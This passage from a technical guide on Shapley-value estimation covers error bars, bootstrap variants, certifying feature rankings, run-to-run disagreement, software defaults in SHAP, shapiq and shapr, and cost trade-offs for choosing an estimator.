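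That library is shapiq, which Maximilian Muschalik and colleagues presented in 2024. It provides ready-made games and implementations of many estimators, which makes comparisons easier to repeat. It is not an independent source of comparisons, however, because Fumagalli is also one of its authors, as is Patrick Kolpaczki, who developed SVARM.

The older findings have better independent support. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, a separate group, also found leverage sampling more accurate than KernelSHAP's sampling, and several groups have confirmed that pairing helps. However, Witter and Fumagalli both co-authored every comparison above that includes OddSHAP or ShapleyOG.

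Averages over many predictions can also hide large errors in individual explanations. For the crime model in the OddSHAP test, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error averaged 0.75 across 30 explanations but had a median of 0.27, so a few explanations were much less accurate than the rest. OddSHAP's average and median were closer, at 0.13 and 0.08.

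## How can a user tell whether an estimate is accurate enough?

Benchmarks measure error against exact Shapley values, but users who need an estimator don't have those values. They can still use the spread within a sample to estimate how much another run would probably differ, though the spread gives almost no information about bias.

### Standard errors from a single run

In permutation sampling, the standard error of a feature's estimated Shapley value is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the feature's contributions over M orderings. The user can estimate s from the same run, and the estimated Shapley value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. For feature 2 of the three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, 100 orderings give an interval of about ±0.2. If each ordering is paired with its reverse, the two are not independent, so the average of each pair counts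 as one observation.

The standard error formula can understate the error when large contributions are rare. Suppose a feature contributes 10 in 1% of orderings and 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.1. A random sample of 100 orderings has a 37% chance of missing every nonzero contribution, and the estimate and its standard error would then both be 0.

The worst-case guarantee for permutation sampling avoids this problem because it depends on the range of possible values instead of the observed spread. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proves a version based on the range of a feature's contributions, which the user must know in advance. In the three-feature game, this version requires about 240 orderings to keep the error below 0.2 with 95% confidence.

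KernelSHAP estimates all the features' values in a single regression, so it has no separate contributions to average. Covert and Lee divide the sampled coalitions into batches, run the regression on each batch, and measure how much the results vary. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so the variance of the full run is roughly the variance between batches divided by the number of batches. For example, if a feature's values have a standard deviation of 0.09 across 20 batches of 100 coalitions, the standard error for all 2,000 coalitions is about 0.02. The unbiased variant of KernelSHAP doesn't need batches, because its covariance can be estimated directly from the sampled coalition values.

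### Bootstrapping when coalitions cannot repeat

A bootstrap estimates variance by recomputing the Shapley values on many random resamples of the coalitions already evaluated. The ordinary bootstrap draws with replacement, which overstates the uncertainty if the original sample covers a large share of all coalitions. It would give a positive standard error even if the user had evaluated every coalition and so had the exact answer.

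Aanes corrects this with the Symmetric bootstrap. Suppose the sample contains n of the N coalitions of a given size. Each resample drops n(1 − n/N)/2 of them, counts an equal number twice and keeps the rest once. With 20 of 40 coalitions, it drops five, doubles five and keeps ten. When n = N, every resample is identical to the sample, so the estimated variance is correctly zero.

Aanes compared the Symmetric bootstrap with the older Doubled half bootstrap and the bootstrap built into the *shapr* package, checking each against the actual spread over 300 runs. With 5 features and 16 coalitions, the Doubled half bootstrap did poorly, partly because about a sixth of its resamples could not determine the regression coefficients. The Symmetric bootstrap gave slightly low standard errors for some features, and *shapr* gave slightly high ones. With 16 features and 402 coalitions, the Symmetric and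 Doubled half bootstraps, which are both meant for sampling without replacement, were accurate, while *shapr* understated the spread for most features. The tests used one dataset and linear models, so they don't establish how the methods behave on games with strong interactions.

### Gaussian-process posteriors

ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG need no resampling, because their Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the whole vector of Shapley values. The distribution includes the correlations between these values, so a user can also calculate the probability that one feature's Shapley value exceeds another's.

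These probabilities depend on the fitted model of the game. In Rundel and colleagues' formulas, the posterior covariance, like the information gain, depends on the coalition values only through the similarity factors. If the fitted factors make the game look smoother than it is, the intervals will be too narrow, and the formulas do not correct for uncertainty about the factors.

Errors in the coalition values can also make an interval unreliable. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) used exact games to check intervals for the effects of single words in classifiers that return a probability for each option a caller supplies. When the returned probabilities were rounded to two decimals, no tested method gave calibrated intervals. Rounding can shift a contribution by up to 0.01, and the same coalition gets the same rounding error every time, so further sampling does not remove the error.

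### What the error bars leave out

Chen and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, and an error bar from coalition sampling covers only one of them, the error from estimating the sum over coalitions. The wrong removal rule, a lasso penalty or an uncorrected tree proxy can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

A standard error computed from the spread across sampled coalitions omits the error from the choice of background rows if every coalition uses the same K rows. Interventional TreeSHAP can estimate that error because it can compute a separate Shapley value for each background row. The standard deviation of a feature's values across the rows, divided by √K, is the standard error from the choice of rows. In permutation sampling, if each ordering uses a freshly drawn row, the standard deviation of a feature's contributions across orderings, divided by the square root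 of the number of orderings, covers the error from sampling both orderings and rows.

A user who knows the two parts of the error separately can decide whether to sample more coalitions or more background rows. The squares of independent standard errors add, so 0.02 from coalitions and 0.05 from background rows give a total of 0.054. Quadrupling the number of rows reduces the total to 0.032, but quadrupling the number of coalitions reduces it only to 0.051.

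### Size of error or order of features?

Many users read only the ranking, and an error that looks small can still reverse it. Suppose two features have true values of 0.30 and 0.25, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard errors of 0.05. The estimated difference then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.071$$

The features come out in the wrong order when the estimated difference is below zero. Zero is 0.71 standard errors below the mean difference, so this happens about 24% of the time. To reduce that to 2.5%, the mean must be 1.96 standard errors above zero, which takes (1.96/0.707)² ≈ 7.7 times as many samples. Even then, a two-sided test at the 5% level would confirm the order only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 16 times the original number of samples.

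Estimates for different features are usually not independent when they come from the same orderings. In the three-feature game, the contributions of features 2 and 3 add up to 2 in every ordering, so an overestimate of one is an equal underestimate of the other. After 100 orderings, each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, but their difference has a standard error of 0.20 instead of the 0.14 given by the formula for independent estimates. Taking the difference within each ordering and computing the standard error from those differences is safer.

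Covert and Lee's rule stops sampling when the largest standard error is less than a fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The user can also forecast how many coalitions this will take, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If 2,000 coalitions give a largest standard error of 0.02 and the gap is 0.6, the ratio is 1/30, so reaching 1/100 takes about 11 times as many coalitions, or 22,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high and improved as the sample grew.

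For a ranking, this rule can stop too late or too early. With a span of 0.6 and t = 0.01, it requires a standard error of 0.006. Ranking a feature with a Shapley value of 0.30 above one with a value of 0.25, with a 2.5% chance of error, requires a standard error of only 0.018, so the rule uses about nine times as many samples as necessary. But with a standard error of 0.006, the estimates would still put two features with values of 0.300 and 0.295 in the wrong order 28% of the time.

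*SkillShapley* (2026), which attributes the performance of language-model agents to the steps in their instructions, argues for a stopping criterion tied more closely to the ranking of those steps. Its coalition values come from a few benchmark tasks and are too coarse for near-zero error to be realistic. The method therefore stops when its uncertainty signal shows diminishing returns, on the grounds that further evaluations would only refine differences too small to matter. This saves computation but does not guarantee that the ranking is correct. If the estimator is biased, the ranking can also stabilize in the wrong order.

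### Certifying the top features

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a test that controls the chance of a wrong ranking. The test checks whether the top feature is significantly above all the others, then repeats the check for the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. The ranks that pass are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, provided the estimates are unbiased, approximately normal and independent. KernelSHAP's estimates are somewhat correlated, but the error rates stayed at or below α in every experiment.

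One study ran each of two estimators 50 times on 30 inputs from each of five datasets. On German Credit, which had 20 features in the version used, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at α = 0.05. At α = 0.2, the median number of verified ranks was two.

A user can't simply keep sampling until the test passes, because each additional test is another chance of a false positive. For two features with equal values, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of declaring a difference at some point. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this:

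- SPRT-SHAP runs KernelSHAP with a stricter test that remains valid however often the user checks it.
- StableSHAP samples each feature separately. If two features are too close to separate, it discards their samples and draws new, larger ones for those two only.

StableSHAP takes few samples for features whose rank is already clear. For one census prediction, it used only the initial 100 samples for the top feature. SPRT-SHAP is more conservative. It certified the set of the top five features in all ten combinations of dataset and error rate, but it certified their order in only one. The set is easier to certify because this only requires separating the fifth feature from the sixth.

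No method can certify the order of two features with equal values. *SHAP@k* (2023) avoids the problem with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, under which a feature outside the true top k counts as correct if its value is within a chosen tolerance of theirs. With a tolerance above 0.05, for example, a feature with a value of 0.25 could be returned in place of one with a value of 0.30.

### How much do repeated runs disagree?

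Hwang and colleagues measured what happens when users skip these precautions. They use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where the same method gives different explanations of the same prediction. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, and explained each test input five times with 100 background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions. In one set of runs they changed only the explainer's random seed, and in another they retrained the model with a new seed and kept the explainer's settings fixed.

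The table covers one neural network, the FT-Transformer. The model was fixed, and KernelSHAP used random background rows. The middle columns give the share of pairs of runs that disagreed.

| Dataset | Features | Different top three | Different top feature | Top feature not the same in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4% | 8% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Census income | 8 | 24% | – | – |
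| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 43% | 68% |

Almost no pair of attribution vectors was farther apart than the study's threshold, so a user who monitored only that distance would have missed the changes in ranking. Confident predictions did not reliably have more stable rankings than uncertain ones, and for several models on Give Me Some Credit, their rankings could vary more.

For the three datasets with at most ten features, the budget covered every coalition, so the disagreement came from the background rows. On Diabetes, the disagreement fell to about zero when every run used all 313 training rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and even with all its training rows, the top-three sets still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Coalition sampling was the main remaining source of randomness in those runs.

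On the two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than changing the explainer's random seed did, though not for every model. On the two larger datasets, the explainer's seed had the larger effect. Disagreement after retraining may not be estimation error, since two models with similar accuracy can use the features differently. A larger sampling budget would not remove disagreement that arises this way.

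Disagreement was worse in a test with 278 features from heart recordings. KernelSHAP used its lasso option to keep ten nonzero features per explanation, and the top three differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. The choice of those ten was also unstable, so the result reflects the lasso option as well as the small budget.

### Checks to run before relying on an estimate

The simplest check is to repeat the explanation with new seeds. Each run should draw new coalitions and new background rows, and a second set of runs with the background rows fixed shows how much of the spread comes from the coalitions alone. Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, typically within about 35% of the true one, but they are enough to show whether the top feature keeps changing. Setting a seed may not make a run reproducible, because Hwang's group found that KernelSHAP's seed did not control all of its internal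 randomness.

Repeated runs cannot reveal a bias they all share, but a run with four times as many samples can reveal a bias that shrinks as samples are added. If the first estimate has a standard error of s and the second run is independent, their difference should have a standard error of about 1.1s, so a shift of more than about 2.2s is a warning of bias. It is also worth trying a larger background set separately.

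A user can measure the total estimation error directly only by comparing the estimate with the exact Shapley values for the same problem. For a tree ensemble, Interventional TreeSHAP computes these values if it uses the same background rows and explains the same output. For other models, the user can create a smaller problem by holding all but about twelve features at the explicand's values, then compare the estimator's results with exact values computed from every coalition of the remaining features (4,096 coalitions for twelve features). This tests the estimator and its settings on the real model, but the smaller problem is easier, so the test may miss errors caused by interactions among many features.

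### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and propose a checklist for reporting them. For a Shapley estimate, the reader needs to know:

- which output the values explain, such as a probability or its log-odds
- the removal rule, and the number and source of the background rows
- the estimator, software version, budget and any penalty
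- how many runs the analyst made, and what changed between them
- the standard errors and the ranks that the evidence supports

In an example from Hwang and colleagues, the model gave a loan applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. No two of the five estimation runs agreed on the top three features.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
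| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But any single run would have given this applicant, too, three reasons for the rating that seemed definite. If more computation cannot settle the order, the report should list the leading features as tied.

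## Which estimator should a practitioner choose?

Before choosing an estimator, a practitioner needs to decide which removal rule fits the question and check whether the model class has an exact algorithm for that rule. These two steps often determine the choice. Linear models and tree ensembles need no coalition sampling for marginal Shapley values, and with about 15 features or fewer, a computer can usually evaluate every coalition. Sampling is mainly for neural networks and remote models with more than about 15 features.

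### A procedure

1. Choose the removal rule and the output to explain. The marginal rule suits questions about how the model uses its inputs, and a single baseline is enough if there is one natural reference input. The conditional rule suits questions about what the features reveal, including features that the model does not use directly.
2. Look for an exact algorithm for that model, rule and output, such as LinearSHAP for a linear score or Interventional TreeSHAP or Woodelf for trees. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is exact for a different rule, so it is not a substitute.
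3. Count the features and work out how long all 2ᵈ coalitions would take. If there is time, evaluate them all.
4. Otherwise, choose an estimator from the table below.
5. Run a pilot on a few dozen explicands, measure the standard errors, and then set the budget for the full run.

The number of features in step 3 includes only those whose values differ from the background. SHAP's exact explainer skips the others, because replacing a feature with the value it already has changes nothing. If a model has 40 yes-or-no features and the explicand matches a single baseline on 28 of them, 12 features remain and the game has 4,096 coalitions.

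| Situation | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 coalition values per feature | Paired permutation sampling or LeverageSHAP |
| From 10 to a few dozen per feature | LeverageSHAP |
| More than that | OddSHAP or Regression MSR |
| At least 0.1 seconds per coalition value, one at a time | ShapleyOG |
| Hundreds of features, most with contributions that hardly vary | Adaptive sampling, feature by feature |
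| Many thousands of explanations from one stable model | Learned explainer |

Paired permutation sampling is a sensible default for practitioners who don't want to install research code. It is unbiased, and its standard errors can be estimated without modelling the game. Regression and proxy methods do better in the benchmarks at larger budgets, so switching to one of them makes sense if the pilot's standard errors are too large.

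### What a run costs

For any estimator that averages each coalition value over K background rows, the running time is roughly

$$\text{time}=N\times m\times K\times t$$

where N is the number of explanations, m the number of coalition values for each, and t the time per model call. For 1,000 explanations with m = 2,000, K = 100 and t = 0.1 milliseconds, this comes to 2 × 10⁸ calls, or about 5.6 hours. Most models process a batch of inputs much faster than the same inputs one by one, so t should come from timing a realistic batch.

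Halving m or K halves the time, but they affect different errors. Suppose the pilot gives a standard error of 0.02 from the choice of coalitions and 0.05 from the choice of rows. The table shows how different settings change these errors and their total:

| m | K | Time | Error from coalitions | Error from rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.6 hours | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
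| 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 hours | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 2.8 hours | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| 800 | 250 | 5.6 hours | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

Here, halving m barely reduces accuracy. For a fixed running time, the total error is smallest when the two parts are equal, as in the last row.

Permutation sampling can avoid the trade-off by drawing a new background row for each ordering. With 50 features, the 200,000 calls used for one explanation above would cover about 4,000 orderings, each with its own row. SHAP's permutation explainer instead evaluates each coalition on the whole background set, so this method requires a short custom loop.

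### Grouping features

Another way to reduce computation is to lower d by treating several features as one player, present or absent together. Fifty features in 12 groups form only 4,096 coalitions. Natural groups include several measures of income, or the 0/1 columns that encode one categorical variable. Grouping also makes the marginal rule's inputs more realistic, because all the features in a group take their values from the same person.

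A single Shapley value for a group of features doesn't show how the credit divides within the group, and large effects can cancel. A group value of 0 could come from one feature that adds 0.3 and another that subtracts 0.3. Grouping also changes rankings. Three income features worth 0.1 each rank below a debt feature worth 0.2, but as a group worth 0.3 they rank above it. An analyst should therefore choose the groups before looking at any attributions.

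A group's value can also differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values, because an interaction is split equally among the groups it involves rather than among the individual features. The two are equal for interactions between two features. But for x₁·x₂·x₃, with the explicand at (1, 1, 1) and absent features set to 0, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If features 1 and 2 form a group, the group gets 1/2, while their separate values sum to 2/3.

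Owen values also divide each group's credit among its members. They average over only those orderings that keep each group's members next to each other. In the same example they are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so feature 3 gets twice as much as each of the others, although all three play identical roles. For 50 features in ten groups of five, exact Owen values need at most 163,840 coalitions, compared with about 10¹⁵ for Shapley values.

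SHAP's partition explainer computes Owen values for a hierarchy of feature groups, which the package can build from the correlations between features. The explainer's running time grows only as d² if the hierarchy is balanced. BBVA AI Factory's *Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* is a case study of a stacked model with strongly correlated features. In that study, Owen and Shapley values differed enough to affect the interpretation significantly. Owen values are therefore not a quick approximation to Shapley values, and practitioners should state which kind they are reporting.

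Users who want to set the hierarchy themselves can use the coalition explainer, which SHAP added in version 0.48.0. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* also runs it with a flat hierarchy, which gives ordinary Shapley values. Running the explainer with both hierarchies on a few explicands shows how much the grouping changes the attributions.

### What the software does by default

`shap.Explainer` chooses an algorithm from the model and the masker, the object that carries out the removal rule. SHAP's *_explainer.py* contains the selection rules, in this order:

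- For linear, tree and additive models that it recognizes, it uses the matching model-specific algorithm.
- For other models with ordinary tabular background data, it evaluates every coalition if there are at most 10 features, and uses permutation sampling if there are more.
- For tabular data with a feature hierarchy, it raises the limit for exact computation to 32 features.
- For text and images with a hierarchy, it uses the partition explainer, so the user gets Owen values.

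These thresholds may change between versions, but the type of the returned object shows which algorithm is in use. Automatic selection never chooses KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, and it skips exact computation in some cases where that would be practical. According to SHAP's guidance, exact computation works well below about 15 features, so a user with 12 features should request `algorithm="exact"`.

The default budgets vary widely:

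| Software | Default coalition budget | Default background |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, permutation explainer | 500 evaluations | At most 100 rows |
| SHAP, `KernelExplainer` | 2d + 2,048 | All rows supplied |
| shapiq, `TabularExplainer` | None: the user must set it | Marginal removal |
| shapr, `explain` | All coalitions up to 5 features, then until stable | The user must choose the method |
| *permshap* in R | All coalitions up to 8 features, then until precise | 200 rows |

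The figure of 500 comes from Tessl, which publishes a copy of SHAP's programming interface. Each forward and reverse pass through d features takes 2(d + 1) evaluations, so 500 is enough for only four full passes with 50 features, and for less than one with 250. Four passes may give a useful first estimate, but they are too few to rank features with similar Shapley values reliably. The older `shap_values` call runs ten passes by default.

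The 100-row limit comes from SHAP's default masker, which subsamples any larger background set unless the user raises `max_samples`. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the package logs a message when it subsamples.

`KernelExplainer` uses plenty of samples by default but has a more serious problem. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's default lasso setting has kept only ten features, so at least 40 features in a 50-feature model get a value of zero unless the user turns the penalty off. SHAP's documentation also suggests using k-means to summarize a large background set, although k-means centres did much worse than random rows in tests by Hwang and colleagues.

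shapiq uses KernelSHAP for tabular data unless the user names another approximator, and it has no default budget. Its main entry point switches to specialized explainers for tree models and for TabPFN. It also offers conditional removal, including the Gaussian and copula methods.

*shapr* is the natural choice for conditional Shapley values, and the user must specify how to estimate them. With six or more features, it adds coalitions until the standard deviation of every Shapley value is below 2% of the range of the values. There is no upper limit on the number of coalitions, so a user with many features should set `max_n_coalitions`. In R, *permshap* also samples until its estimates are precise enough, and it returns standard errors.

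### A boosted-tree credit model with 50 features

A lender who wants to know why an applicant's predicted risk is higher than that of typical approved applicants needs the marginal rule, with approved applicants as the background. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact values for this rule. It needs no coalition budget, so the only number to choose is K, the number of background rows, and 1,000 is a reasonable start. In SHAP, this means wrapping the background data in `shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)`. For explaining many applicants, Woodelf can use every approved applicant as background.

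The remaining error comes from the choice of background rows. With K = 1,000, the standard error is about 3% of the standard deviation of a feature's Shapley values across those rows. The lender can split the background into two random halves and see whether the top reasons agree. It should also confirm that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average on the intended scale, because a boosted classifier's exact values are usually in log-odds.

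A regulator might instead ask whether the same model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features. The tree algorithm cannot answer that, because it gives zero to any feature the model doesn't use. Answering this requires the conditional rule. With 50 features, that means using VAEAC or a masked surrogate in *shapr*, with a cap of perhaps 2,000 coalitions. The analyst can choose between the two by comparing how well each one's v(S) predicts the model's output on rows outside the training set.

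### An image classifier with 16 patches

Replacing absent patches with grey makes this a baseline game, so K = 1. If the network takes a millisecond per image in batches, evaluating all 65,536 coalitions takes 66 seconds for each image explained. Exact Shapley values are therefore practical for a handful of images. SHAP does not choose the exact algorithm automatically for 16 features, so the user has to request it and define the patches as the features. Because the sum over coalitions has no error, the user should check the removal rule instead. Repeating the calculation with blurred patches instead of grey ones shows how much the explanation depends on the replacement.

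For 1,000 images, enumerating all coalitions would take 18 hours, while computing about 1,700 coalition values per image would take 28 minutes. In Fumagalli and colleagues' test on a 16-patch vision transformer, the typical error per patch with that many values was about 0.003 for Regression MSR, 0.004 for OddSHAP and 0.006 for LeverageSHAP. Either Regression MSR or OddSHAP would be accurate enough. The practitioner can measure the actual error on this network by enumerating 20 of the images, which takes another 22 minutes.

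### A remote model with 60 features and one second per call

When each call takes one second, K matters most. With m = 2,048, a single baseline takes 34 minutes, ten background rows take 5.7 hours, and 100 rows take more than two days. If the service accepts many rows in one request, it may return all 100 in about the time of one call, which is worth testing before giving up the marginal rule.

Rundel and colleagues designed ShapleyOG for models this slow, and 2,048 values is within the range they tested. ShapleyOG takes about a minute to choose coalitions, which is short compared with the 34 minutes of calls. Its advantage shrinks if the service allows parallel requests. ShapleyOG could send requests in batches between refits, because its choice of coalitions depends on earlier values only through the similarity factors. But with 50 requests at a time, its 2,048 calls would take only about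 41 seconds, so choosing coalitions would take more than half of the total time. At that rate, OddSHAP could collect 6,000 values in two minutes. With about 5,500 values, OddSHAP's mean squared error was a sixteenth of LeverageSHAP's on one synthetic 60-feature model and a quarter on another. Both were tree models, so the gain could be smaller on another kind of model.

The user can check the ShapleyOG values without relying on the Gaussian process by running ten random orderings and their reverses. This takes about 1,180 calls, or 20 minutes if they run one at a time, and gives ten independent estimates per feature. Roughly 57 of the 60 ShapleyOG values should fall within 2.3 standard errors of the averages of these estimates. If many more than three fall outside, the Gaussian process probably fits the game badly. The user should also request unrounded outputs.

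### Millions of explanations a day from one network

Suppose a network makes three million decisions a day and each needs an explanation. If each explanation uses 500 coalition values, and each value takes one 0.1-millisecond run of the network, sampling would keep about two processors busy around the clock. Averaging each value over 100 background rows would raise that to about 174 processors. A learned explainer such as FastSHAP that runs as fast as the network would need five minutes of processor time a day. At this volume, it would almost immediately save more computing time than its training took, unless the network changes every few hours.

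Training may be unnecessary if only some decisions need an explanation. If customers request one for only 1% of decisions, generating those 30,000 explanations on demand by sampling takes about 25 minutes of computing a day, and each has a standard error.

If the practitioner does need that many explanations, the compute budget has to cover training the explainer and auditing it after every model update. An audit could draw 1,000 recent inputs, including unusual ones, and run paired permutation sampling with 10,000 coalition values for each, using the removal rule the explainer learned. This takes about 17 minutes. The explainer's squared error can then be estimated as the average squared distance between its values and the sampled ones, minus the estimated sampling variance.

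That error should be well below the error of always returning the average attribution. The auditor should check the error on the worst few percent of inputs as well as the mean error. For decisions with serious consequences, such as a rejected loan, the operator can use the fast explanation for monitoring and give the customer one from a longer sampling run.
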